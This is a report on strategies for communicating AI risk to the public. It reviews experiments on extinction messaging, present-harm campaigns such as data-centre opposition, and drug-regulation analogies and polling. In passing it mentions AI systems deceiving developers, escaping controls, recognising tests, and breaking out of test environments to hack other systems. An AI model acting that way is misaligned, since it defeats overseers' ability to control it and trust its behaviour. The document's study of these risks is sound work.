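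Warnings of catastrophe could still distract institutions from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms, and notes that an experiment on individuals cannot show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. The record from 2023 is mixed. Three of the four roundtables on risk at that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain covered subjects related to catastrophe. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, its largest grant to the group up to then.

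Some critics also argue that extinction talk serves AI companies by feeding hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes this claim, which requires both that the talk causes the hype and that the hype draws effort away from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the fear of extinction. The paper does accept that executives could distract from present harms by lobbying for self-regulation. That is a good reason to watch what companies ask for, but a weak reason for campaigners outside the companies to keep quiet about extinction.

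### Whether the warning raises support for rules

Experiments on support for regulation are scarcer, and the older ones barely tested catastrophic framing. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment published in 2021, some participants read a one-sentence "Pandora's box" message saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Others read a "social progress" sentence about solving the world's problems. Support for developing AI was 55% after the warning, 59% after the hopeful sentence and 58% with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves. The experiment predates ChatGPT and its warning was only one sentence long, so the small effect is weak evidence of how a campaign would do in 2026.

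A longer text had more effect. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, about 3,000 Americans read either an article of about 400 words on AI's risks, a matching article on its benefits, or a short definition. The risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The benefits article did not reduce the importance people gave to regulation.

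But the risk article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, and mentioned threats such as surveillance and unfeeling robots, so the study is better evidence for warning people about AI in general than about extinction. The comparison is also slightly unfair. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so the remaining readers may have been more attentive than the control group to begin with.

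Kestin and Soares studied the effect of far more exposure to the argument. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about his book for 13 minutes, then spent another 35 answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist there, before taking audience questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They rated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

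The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The share who agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

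An audience that already puts the risk at about even odds is very different from the public. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5%, although they were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to attend and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. There was no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the questions twice. One of the two researchers was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. Their survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument does not necessarily put interested newcomers off, but it did not ask about regulation or action.

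### Whether people shut the message out

The main objection to catastrophic framing is that most people cannot absorb it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe three psychological barriers: people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They argue that prominent warnings of extinction have brought no mass movement since ChatGPT's release, and they report that the extinction theme did worst in their own message test. However, their evidence for the three barriers comes from general psychology, and the test did not examine whether any of them caused the theme's poor result.

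**Thoughts of death** are a proposed barrier based on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message such as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The theory itself is uncertain. In the Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories failed to reproduce a classic finding that thinking about death makes people defend their worldview, although some researchers dispute the analysis.

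Research on fear appeals (messages that describe a threat to persuade people to act) also counts against the objection. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The researchers found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired. The effect was about twice as large when the message also assured people that they could take the recommended action and that it would work (0.43 against 0.21).

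Other researchers treat that assurance as essential. A stricter 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok included only the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy and then measured behaviour. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when confidence was high. Much of this literature concerns health, where a frightened person can get a vaccine or stop smoking. But nobody can personally stop a company from building a dangerous AI system, so a campaign has to persuade people that regulation would work and that their signature or vote could help bring it about.

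*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, tested something close to this view in an experiment that randomly gave 1,200 Americans one of three articles or none. All three articles warned that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One described only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

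The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. This is evidence against the idea that people dismiss messages about death. The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences among the three could be due to chance. Roniger attributed part of the hopeful article's advantage to readers finding it more credible and having more faith that regulation would work.

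She urges caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and used only one article for each tone, but her results match the fear-appeal research. They also complicate the choice between a plain and a soft message, because the hopeful article described catastrophe plainly and added what people could do about it.

Climate campaigners have been arguing about the same question for longer. In a 2011 paper called *Apocalypse Soon?*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students a news article on global warming that ended either in disaster or with possible solutions. The disastrous ending increased scepticism about global warming among students who believed strongly that the world is just. In a second experiment, with 45 people, dire videos made participants more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions if they had first been prompted to think of the world as just.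 Both samples were small, though people often cite the results as evidence against doom messages.

A much larger study, by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), got different results when it tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. No intervention increased the time people spent on a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. If people respond similarly to messages about AI, frightening ones will spread well, but campaigners will be wrong to take the sharing as a sign that people are ready to do anything harder.

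One part of the death objection, that people who dislike thinking about death will scroll past the warning, has not been tested for AI. Participants in an experiment read what the researcher gives them, and the Harvard audience was already interested enough to attend. To measure how many people skip the warning outside a study, researchers would have to place competing messages in real news feeds and count how many people stop to read each one.

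People tend to underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times its original size after ten years, but someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 in the first year and expects the same increase each year will predict 11. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments showing that even educated people who know about this bias make the mistake, and infer that scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI will feel unrealistic. None of the AI experiments above tested that inference. The bias is a problem for messages that depend on a timetable, such as a forecast that AI will transform the world by a certain year. But people can accept the claim "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" without estimating growth, because it is about what would happen, not when. Misjudging growth would make them feel less urgency, so the bias may reduce salience more than agreement.

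**Dangers nobody has lived through.** Laboratory studies have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues argue from this that people will struggle to engage with extinction by AI, which has no precedent and which films have made look like fantasy. García Martínez's account offers some informal support. The obstacles she lists from Parliament are mostly problems of belief, and she does not mention anyone refusing to think about death. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, a parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop anything dangerous, and other people assumed a scheming machine would have to be conscious.

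The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas, is a useful test of how the barriers relate to each other. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it influenced opinion and policy, and attribute this to memories of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the bombed cities of the Second World War, which let viewers picture the attack. If they are right, mass death did not put the audience off, and the barrier that matters for AI is that people have nothing comparable to picture. Campaigners might lower that barrier by citing documented cases of AI systems deceiving their developers or escaping controls, as García Martínez already recommends.

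Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until stories of suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025. Searches are a rough measure of interest, and many other things changed over those years. Politics has also changed since they wrote. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, though a bill from two politicians does not show that there is a mass movement behind it.

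The laboratory finding about self-reference is especially relevant to durable support because it concerns memory. A reader may accept a warning about extinction but remember little of it a month later, because nothing in daily life brings it back to mind. The AI experiments described here measured opinion shortly after the message, and the Harvard survey ended with the event, so none of them could have detected such forgetting.

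## The view that campaigns should start from harms people already see

People encounter other AI risks in daily life. A parent whose teenager confides in a chatbot, or a copywriter who has lost clients to AI, doesn't need a campaign to keep AI in mind. Several organisations therefore recommend framing AI risk around present harms, even to campaigners who most fear catastrophe. They include the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works to raise public concern about AI; the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank; and Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements.

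Supporters of this view argue that people act on harms they already see, and that public pressure over those harms can help pass broader safety rules. There is reasonable evidence that such harms move people more than the risk of extinction does, but very little evidence that the resulting pressure extends to the testing of frontier systems.

### Why start with what is near

Trippenbach and colleagues, who include staff of Seismic and the Centre, begin their argument with psychology. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, so a single vivid case can make a harm feel widespread. People also find it easier to relate nearby harms to themselves. A parent, for example, can imagine a child in trouble far more easily than a world run by machines.

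The paper also draws on a survey that Seismic ran in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, unemployment or mental health. But 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of many pressures that make life less secure, and that those who like it best tend to be doing well already. If they are right, a campaign can connect AI to work and family, which people already care about, and need not make AI a priority from scratch.

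A campaign also wouldn't have to persuade everyone. The researchers sorted their respondents into 20 groups and recommend focusing on two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, mostly hold white-collar jobs that they fear losing, and protest more often than average. "World Guardians" are somewhat older and better off, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about society than about their own jobs. Together, the two groups include about 51 million people across the five countries. However, the researchers chose them partly because they already take civic action, so their activism doesn't show whether any message would work on them.

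The climate movement is the usual model. Its campaigners made a global danger tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, draws a similar conclusion from experience of government policy work. In AI Now's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she says such work will fail unless campaigners build grassroots power by showing that AI affects "people's material lives".

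### Eighteen messages, ranked

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which harms would move people. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

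Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. On an ordinary rating scale people can call everything important, whereas here they have to choose. A simple way to score the answers is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

With these numbers, each message would appear about 3,500 times. If people chose one as best 1,100 times and as worst 750 times, its score would be 350 ÷ 3,500, or 0.10.

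Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

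The ranking cannot show that any message changed a mind. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the 18 scores always average zero, and the ranking could look the same whether all of the messages persuaded people or none did. There was no control group, and nobody measured opinions before and after people saw the messages. People may have picked the messages about jobs because they were already worried about jobs. The extinction messages could have increased support for regulation and still lost every comparison.

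Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One mental-health message, in which AI was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme below zero. Poor wording could have lowered the result for existential risk in the same way. The test is evidence against talking about extinction, but not against catastrophic framing in general, because weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic subject too.

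*Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal by a climate communications specialist, treats the test as an early result from a single report that argues for one strategy. That seems fair. The report's focus groups also give a reason to doubt the test's top result. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore be compelling without giving people anything to ask of a politician.

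### What people were willing to act on

Social Change Lab tried to measure action more directly. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back research projects, it described a "mobilization gap" between wide concern about AI and low participation in campaigns. In March 2026 it reported a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act.

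The trial covered 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligent AI. Environmental damage did best and extinction worst, as the lab recounts in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). The lab put the results on an index from 0 to 100:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environment | 100 |
| Jobs | 58 |
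| Relationships | 38 |
| Extinction | 14 |

Since the best argument scored exactly 100, the lab presumably scaled the others against it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were ready to act, and the score of 100 could represent a large or small effect. If each person read only one argument, dividing the sample among the arguments left about 300 people per group, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups was around 0.16 standard deviations. Many of the smaller gaps in the ranking could then be due to chance. The gap between the environment and extinction is less likely to be, particularly as extinction also came last in Seismic's American test.

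The modest score for jobs is more surprising. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a King's College London survey conducted in Britain a month after the trial, found that seven in ten respondents were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses (Euronews, 2026). Worry about jobs apparently doesn't translate easily into action, which fits what Seismic heard in its focus groups. The trial result needn't contradict Seismic's ranking, because Seismic did not include an environmental theme, which outscored jobs in the British trial, and the trial did not cover children's use of AI companions.

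More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines everyone in the study, whichever harm they read about, so it isn't evidence that the environmental argument won more signatures than the extinction one. It is also unusually easy to ask people for a signature when they are already answering a survey. The lab warned in its funding proposal that messages might work in an experiment but fail in a campaign.

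Anger had the strongest association with willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety. People were also readier to act if they saw the harm as happening now, or if they were concerned for others. The link with anger may help explain the environmental result, because people can be angry with a data centre's owner or with whoever approved its planning application. It is also fairly consistent with Roniger's experiment, in which a frightening article raised support for a pause, since fear may be enough to make people agree with a policy even if anger is what leads them to act on it.

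But the lab randomised only what people read, so the link between their anger and their signing is a correlation. As with dread, distrust of technology companies could have caused both, so a campaign that set out to make people angry might not lead more of them to sign.

Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, which complicates a simple contrast between near and distant harms. People may find a catastrophe easier to believe when they can see how it would begin. If so, campaigners who worry about extinction could keep talking about it and explain how it might happen.

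Social Change Lab's funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration limits how far a funder's interests can influence the analysis, but it can't rule out that the researchers, who also study the climate movement, simply wrote the environmental argument better than the others.

### From belief to policy

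An American experiment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) measured how environmental messages about AI affected support for regulation. It randomly assigned 2,142 people to one of five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy and helps to monitor the environment, two read that it consumes as much energy as whole countries, and the fifth read no message. Each message came from a scientist for one group and a journalist for the other.

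The negative text made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29 points worse on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, from an average of about 42 in the control group. That is about 0.16 of a point on a seven-point scale. The increase was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which Brodeur and colleagues used because they had predicted the direction in advance, but it would narrowly have failed the more common two-sided test. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

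So a message about a visible harm can change people's beliefs a lot but their support for policies only a little. The effect on support was no larger than experiments on general warnings about AI would suggest, and it was for environmental rules, the kind of regulation closest to the message.

Part of the reason may be that a campaign can make a harm feel close without changing someone's mind about policy. Psychologists use "psychological distance" to mean how remote an event seems in time, place, social connection or likelihood. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to science funding, and those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 participants, was about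 a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read a story by experts on the same subject.

Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the experts' story did, by almost the same amount on both topics (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading did, and support for science funding by only 0.16 more. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the topic divides people less. They also changed the policy questions between the studies, which could account for some of the difference.

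Neither experiment was about AI risk, but they complicate the case for starting with present harms. Making a danger feel close does not reliably increase support for policy. A danger can also feel close before it has hurt anyone, as the imaginary satellite attack did. A campaign about loss of control could try the same approach, with a story about the reader's own bank, hospital and commute on the day an AI system stops obeying its operators. Nobody seems to have tested such a story against a message about jobs or children.

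### Data centres

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence for starting from nearby harms is the opposition to data centres. When Gallup asked Americans this year about an AI data centre in their area, 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant, a technology that people in the classic studies of risk greatly dreaded. Most Republicans, Democrats and independents opposed the data centre. Opponents most often mentioned water, energy, land, noise and pollution.

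People have acted on these objections. Waging Nonviolence reports that Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails, and that over 500 organisations from 47 states have joined one coalition. *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Republican alarm that the issue might hurt the party in Ohio. Protests about AI safety, by contrast, tend to be tiny. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

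Framing does not explain the whole difference. A data centre needs a zoning decision, a water permit and a vote by local officials, and residents can oppose each of them in person, whereas no council votes on whether a company may train its next model. The research on fear appeals found that threats work better when people believe that their own action will help, and data-centre campaigners can honestly tell people that it will. A leaflet about extinction might do much better than the present ones if it gave people an equally winnable local fight, and a leaflet about jobs might do worse if it gave them nothing to do.

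This may also explain why the data-centre campaigns have avoided a problem that the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies public communication, warns about. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people could design AI for the public good. Stories of harm may lead people to give up, but residents who have just watched the next town defeat a project have less reason to do so.

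Two European cases offer evidence on whether public support lasts. In 2021 Meta proposed a very large data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. The council approved it in December, after residents had petitioned against it and activists had occupied the council building. Within months the national government imposed a moratorium on new sites of that size, opponents won a majority on the council, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up in July 2022, and the Netherlands now restricts the largest centres to two areas.

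In Ireland, the pause came from the grid operator, which stopped connecting data centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. Campaigners had wanted parliament to pass a moratorium, but it never did. The operator's pause lapsed in December 2025, and Waging Nonviolence observes that there was "no political win to defend". The two cases fit the idea that a restriction lasts longer when voters have fought for it, but two cases picked by a supporter of the campaigns can't prove much, and the countries differ in many other ways.

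### Whether the support reaches frontier systems

The obvious objection is that people who win a fight about water will stop campaigning, and the campaigns' demands suggest that many would. Rebbani's *Draining water and straining grids*, a Greenpeace survey of resistance to data centres, lists water use, electricity costs, pollution and land. Global Action Plan's *Tell the Government to stop dirty data centres*, a British petition, asks for a pause on new sites until the government has a plan for them, and for companies to report their power and water use. A joint statement published by EPIC, an American privacy group, calls for moratoria or caps on data centres' energy demand. A government could grant all these requests without anyone checking whether a new model can evade its developers' controls.

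Broader programmes can have the same gap. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office has no heading for frontier testing. Its six headings are workers, children and teenagers, bias, health care, data centres and sharing AI's wealth.

Some people who worry about catastrophe think an alliance would do damage. The writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to adopt crude slogans and unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the issue would overwhelm such a coalition, and gave arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that specialists underestimate the public. But the lab has acknowledged that campaigning on AI is fragmented. An article by one of its staff in Waging Nonviolence (2025) described fights over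 specific AI harms as "disparate and localized", and Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, found civil society divided between people working on immediate harms and those working on extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues answer that rules against different harms share machinery. Public anger about chatbots and children could produce mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability, transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. Once a regulator has those powers, legislators can extend them to catastrophic risks more easily than they could create them from scratch. How convincing this is depends on the rule:

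| Rule won over a present harm | What frontier safety could take from it |
|---|---|
| Age checks on chatbots | Almost nothing |
| Limits on new data centres | Slower growth in computing power, unless developers build elsewhere |
| Reporting of power and water use | A record of where the largest computing sites are |
| Reporting of incidents that harm users | A channel that could also cover loss of control |
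| Independent tests of chatbots that children use | A tester with the power to delay a release, but without the expertise to test for loss of control |

*The second column gives possibilities, not findings.*

The rules that are easiest to win seem to contribute least to broader AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, and say that campaigners would have to present each harm as evidence that AI needs regulation in general. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. They offer it as a way of thinking about AI and don't claim that AI will follow the same path.

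There is some evidence, though it is thin, that attitudes to one aspect of AI carry over to others. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read about AI's energy use also judged its effect on humanity 10.5 points more harshly, though the text was only about the environment. The positive text, about saving energy in buildings, made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. People apparently treat "AI" as a single thing, so concern about one part of it can spread. Bapna's *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* argues that the backlash against data centres reflects distrust of what they power as well as frustration with how companies build them. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, majority support for a local ban on data centres disappeared when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory AI safeguards, so some opponents seem willing to settle for rules on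 AI itself.

None of this shows that a present-harm message raises support for testing frontier systems. A simple experiment could test this by giving people a message about jobs, children or water, then asking whether an independent body should check the most capable models for loss of control before release. Neither Seismic's test nor the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues included that question, and Social Change Lab's petition was for AI regulation in general.

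Legislation gives this view mixed support. In Britain, anger about what social media showed to children helped to produce the Online Safety Act of 2023, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. But the law is still about what online services show and say to their users, and it does not require anyone to find out whether an unreleased model could resist being shut down.

California passed two AI laws in 2025. One regulates companion chatbots, and the other, SB 53, requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The two laws are weak evidence that support for action on visible harms carries over to catastrophic risk, because SB 53 grew out of a stronger catastrophic-risk bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, before lawsuits over chatbot-linked deaths had made chatbots a national issue.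 Trippenbach and colleagues call mobilisation around everyday harms necessary for action against entrenched interests. SB 53 is a counterexample, since it regulates frontier systems and did not grow out of such a campaign. They could fairly reply that the law is modest, because it makes companies disclose what they do about catastrophic risk but does not require an independent tester to approve a model before its release.

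## The view that AI should be compared with food, drugs and other regulated products

Most people know that a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, though few know what California requires of AI developers. Supporters of comparative framing argue that because people already accept restaurant inspections and drug trials, a safety rule for AI will look ordinary to them. The comparison also lets campaigners ask companies to show that AI is safe, rather than having to show that it is dangerous themselves, so the audience doesn't first have to take a side on whether AI could cause extinction.

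Large majorities support AI rules that resemble drug approval, but they support AI rules about as strongly when drugs aren't mentioned. After a White House official compared AI vetting to the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, opponents used "FDA for AI" as a label for what they wanted to prevent.

### Who has used the comparison

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, before ChatGPT existed. The AI Now Institute quotes his argument that complex drugs resemble "black-box algorithms", whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and two co-authors later called for drug-style trials, with the level of scrutiny varying as it does between pharmaceuticals and nutritional supplements. The comparison has appealed to people who distrust AI companies, but also to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.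 In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable systems, set tests for them to pass before release and require independent audits.

The line that a sandwich has more regulation than AI makes a similar complaint. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio used it in a 2025 TED talk, and a listener, mhnabil, adapted it for the title of a blog post, *Even a Sandwich Has More Rules Than AI*. One blogger is hardly evidence of public impact, but the line is easy to repeat, which matters for a message that has to last. However, it doesn't specify what rules AI needs.

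### How an analogy persuades

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that people understand an analogy by matching relationships, not appearances. An AI model looks nothing like a pill, but a company makes both, the public uses both, and someone outside the company could check both. Once people see this, they can carry over three things from drugs to AI.

- **A category.** AI becomes a product instead of, say, speech or scientific research. People expect governments to regulate products, but few would want a licence for books.
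- **An institution.** People can picture an independent agency that may refuse permission, so a campaigner doesn't have to describe one.
- **An expectation.** Tests come before sale, the seller provides the evidence, and a product without evidence stays off the market.

An audience may accept some parts of the comparison and reject others. Someone who distrusts the FDA might agree that AI is a product and that its makers should test it, but oppose a similar agency for AI. People may also draw conclusions the campaigner never intended, such as that AI has a safe dose.

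The comparison probably has a small effect. In a 2002 meta-analysis of experiments on metaphor, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found that metaphorical messages were only slightly more persuasive than literal ones, with a correlation of 0.07. That is roughly 0.14 standard deviations, or five to six percentage points if 80% of people already agree. A comparison with drug approval is more literal than most metaphors, so this figure is only a rough guide.

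### Where AI resembles a drug, and where it doesn't

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then tests the drug on people in three phases, usually moving from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The company submits the results to the FDA, which aims to finish a standard review within about ten months of accepting the application. Approval covers a particular use, dose and label. After approval, the company must report serious side effects, and the FDA can demand new warnings or withdraw its approval.

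| Feature of drug regulation | Where AI fits | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | Developers release named versions | Behaviour changes with further training, users' instructions and connected software |
| Measurable harm | Testers can check whether a model can break into a computer | Experts disagree about how to test for loss of control |
| Trials before approval | Developers can give outsiders early access | Tests cover a tiny share of possible uses, and models can sometimes recognise a test |
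| Monitoring after sale | Developers can monitor models on their own servers | They cannot monitor copies that other people run |
| Power to withdraw | Developers can switch off a model on their own servers for everyone | Nobody can recall a model that anyone may download |

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) accepts the problem of the changing product, but argues that drug-style review could start with cybersecurity. Testers can establish whether a software flaw exists and whether a model exploits it, but it is much harder to establish whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Cybersecurity would be a sensible place for a regulator to begin, although it leaves out most of what worries people who fear catastrophe.

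Trials are the weakest part of the comparison. Even drug trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, a rough upper limit that statisticians get by dividing three by the number of patients. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and went on sale in 1999, but Merck withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

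The same arithmetic is more worrying for AI. A model that behaves well in 3,000 test runs could still misbehave once in every 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times in a million. Even this assumes that real use resembles the tests. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a trial of this size without failures offers little reassurance.

Approval before sale may also come too late. A drug in a laboratory freezer cannot harm the public, but the Democratic congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that AI companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A regulator that first sees a model when its developer wants to release it would miss such dangers. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might need to license the development of frontier models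 as well as their release.

### Food and aircraft

The sandwich line suggests stricter control than food law imposes. A café may need a permit to open, but nobody has to approve its recipes. Most packaged food also goes on sale without prior approval, though some new additives need it. Food safety relies mainly on hygiene rules, inspections and recalls. Inspection isn't always consistent, either. The US Government Accountability Office used to point out that inspectors visited makers of packaged open-faced meat sandwiches daily and makers of closed ones about once every five years, because different agencies were responsible for them.

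An AI regulator modelled on food safety would inspect developers' security and procedures, collect reports of incidents, and order companies to pull faulty models. That could work well for harms that begin small and show up quickly. It is poorly suited to catastrophes, because a recall comes after the damage. If a campaigner uses the sandwich line to argue for testing AI before release, opponents can also easily reply that sandwiches don't need to be tested before they are sold.

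In some ways, aviation is a closer comparison for AI than food or drugs. The US regulator approves an aircraft's design and the factory's production system, and it must also approve major design changes. A similar rule could require approval when a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools. Separate investigators study crashes and publish the causes, and the regulator can ground a whole fleet.

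Aviation also shows the risk of letting companies assess the safety of their own products. The regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, because the companies it would have to check have much of the expertise and most of the access to the systems.

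### What the polls measured

The best-known poll to use the comparison dates from April 2023, when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. It estimated that 70% of the public would say yes and 21% no. Monmouth University had asked nearly the same question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed.

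*Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, covered AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. The 3,610 registered voters surveyed read a briefing and arguments on both sides. The programme describes the proposed rules as similar to the FDA's regulation of drugs, but respondents may not have read that comparison. Support was 81% for testing systems before use, 77% for government audits and 72% for making companies disclose how they trained a system.

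The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reported a May 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans. The socially conservative institute asked about a White House proposal to vet AI systems before release, and 82% of voters supported it.

Two polls whose questions about regulation did not mention drugs provide a rough contrast. In November 2022, a Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE found 82% support for government regulation of AI. Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

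| Poll | Question | Support | By party or vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, 2023 | FDA-like agency | 55% | – |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | FDA-like agency | 70% | – |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2024 | Test before use | 81% | Republicans 76%, Democrats 88% |
| Institute for Family Studies, 2026 | White House vetting before release | 82% | Trump voters 90%, Harris voters 79% |
| Harris-MITRE, 2022 | Government regulation, no comparison | 82% | – |
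| Gallup | Safety rules even if slower, no comparison | 80% | Republicans 79%, Democrats 88% |

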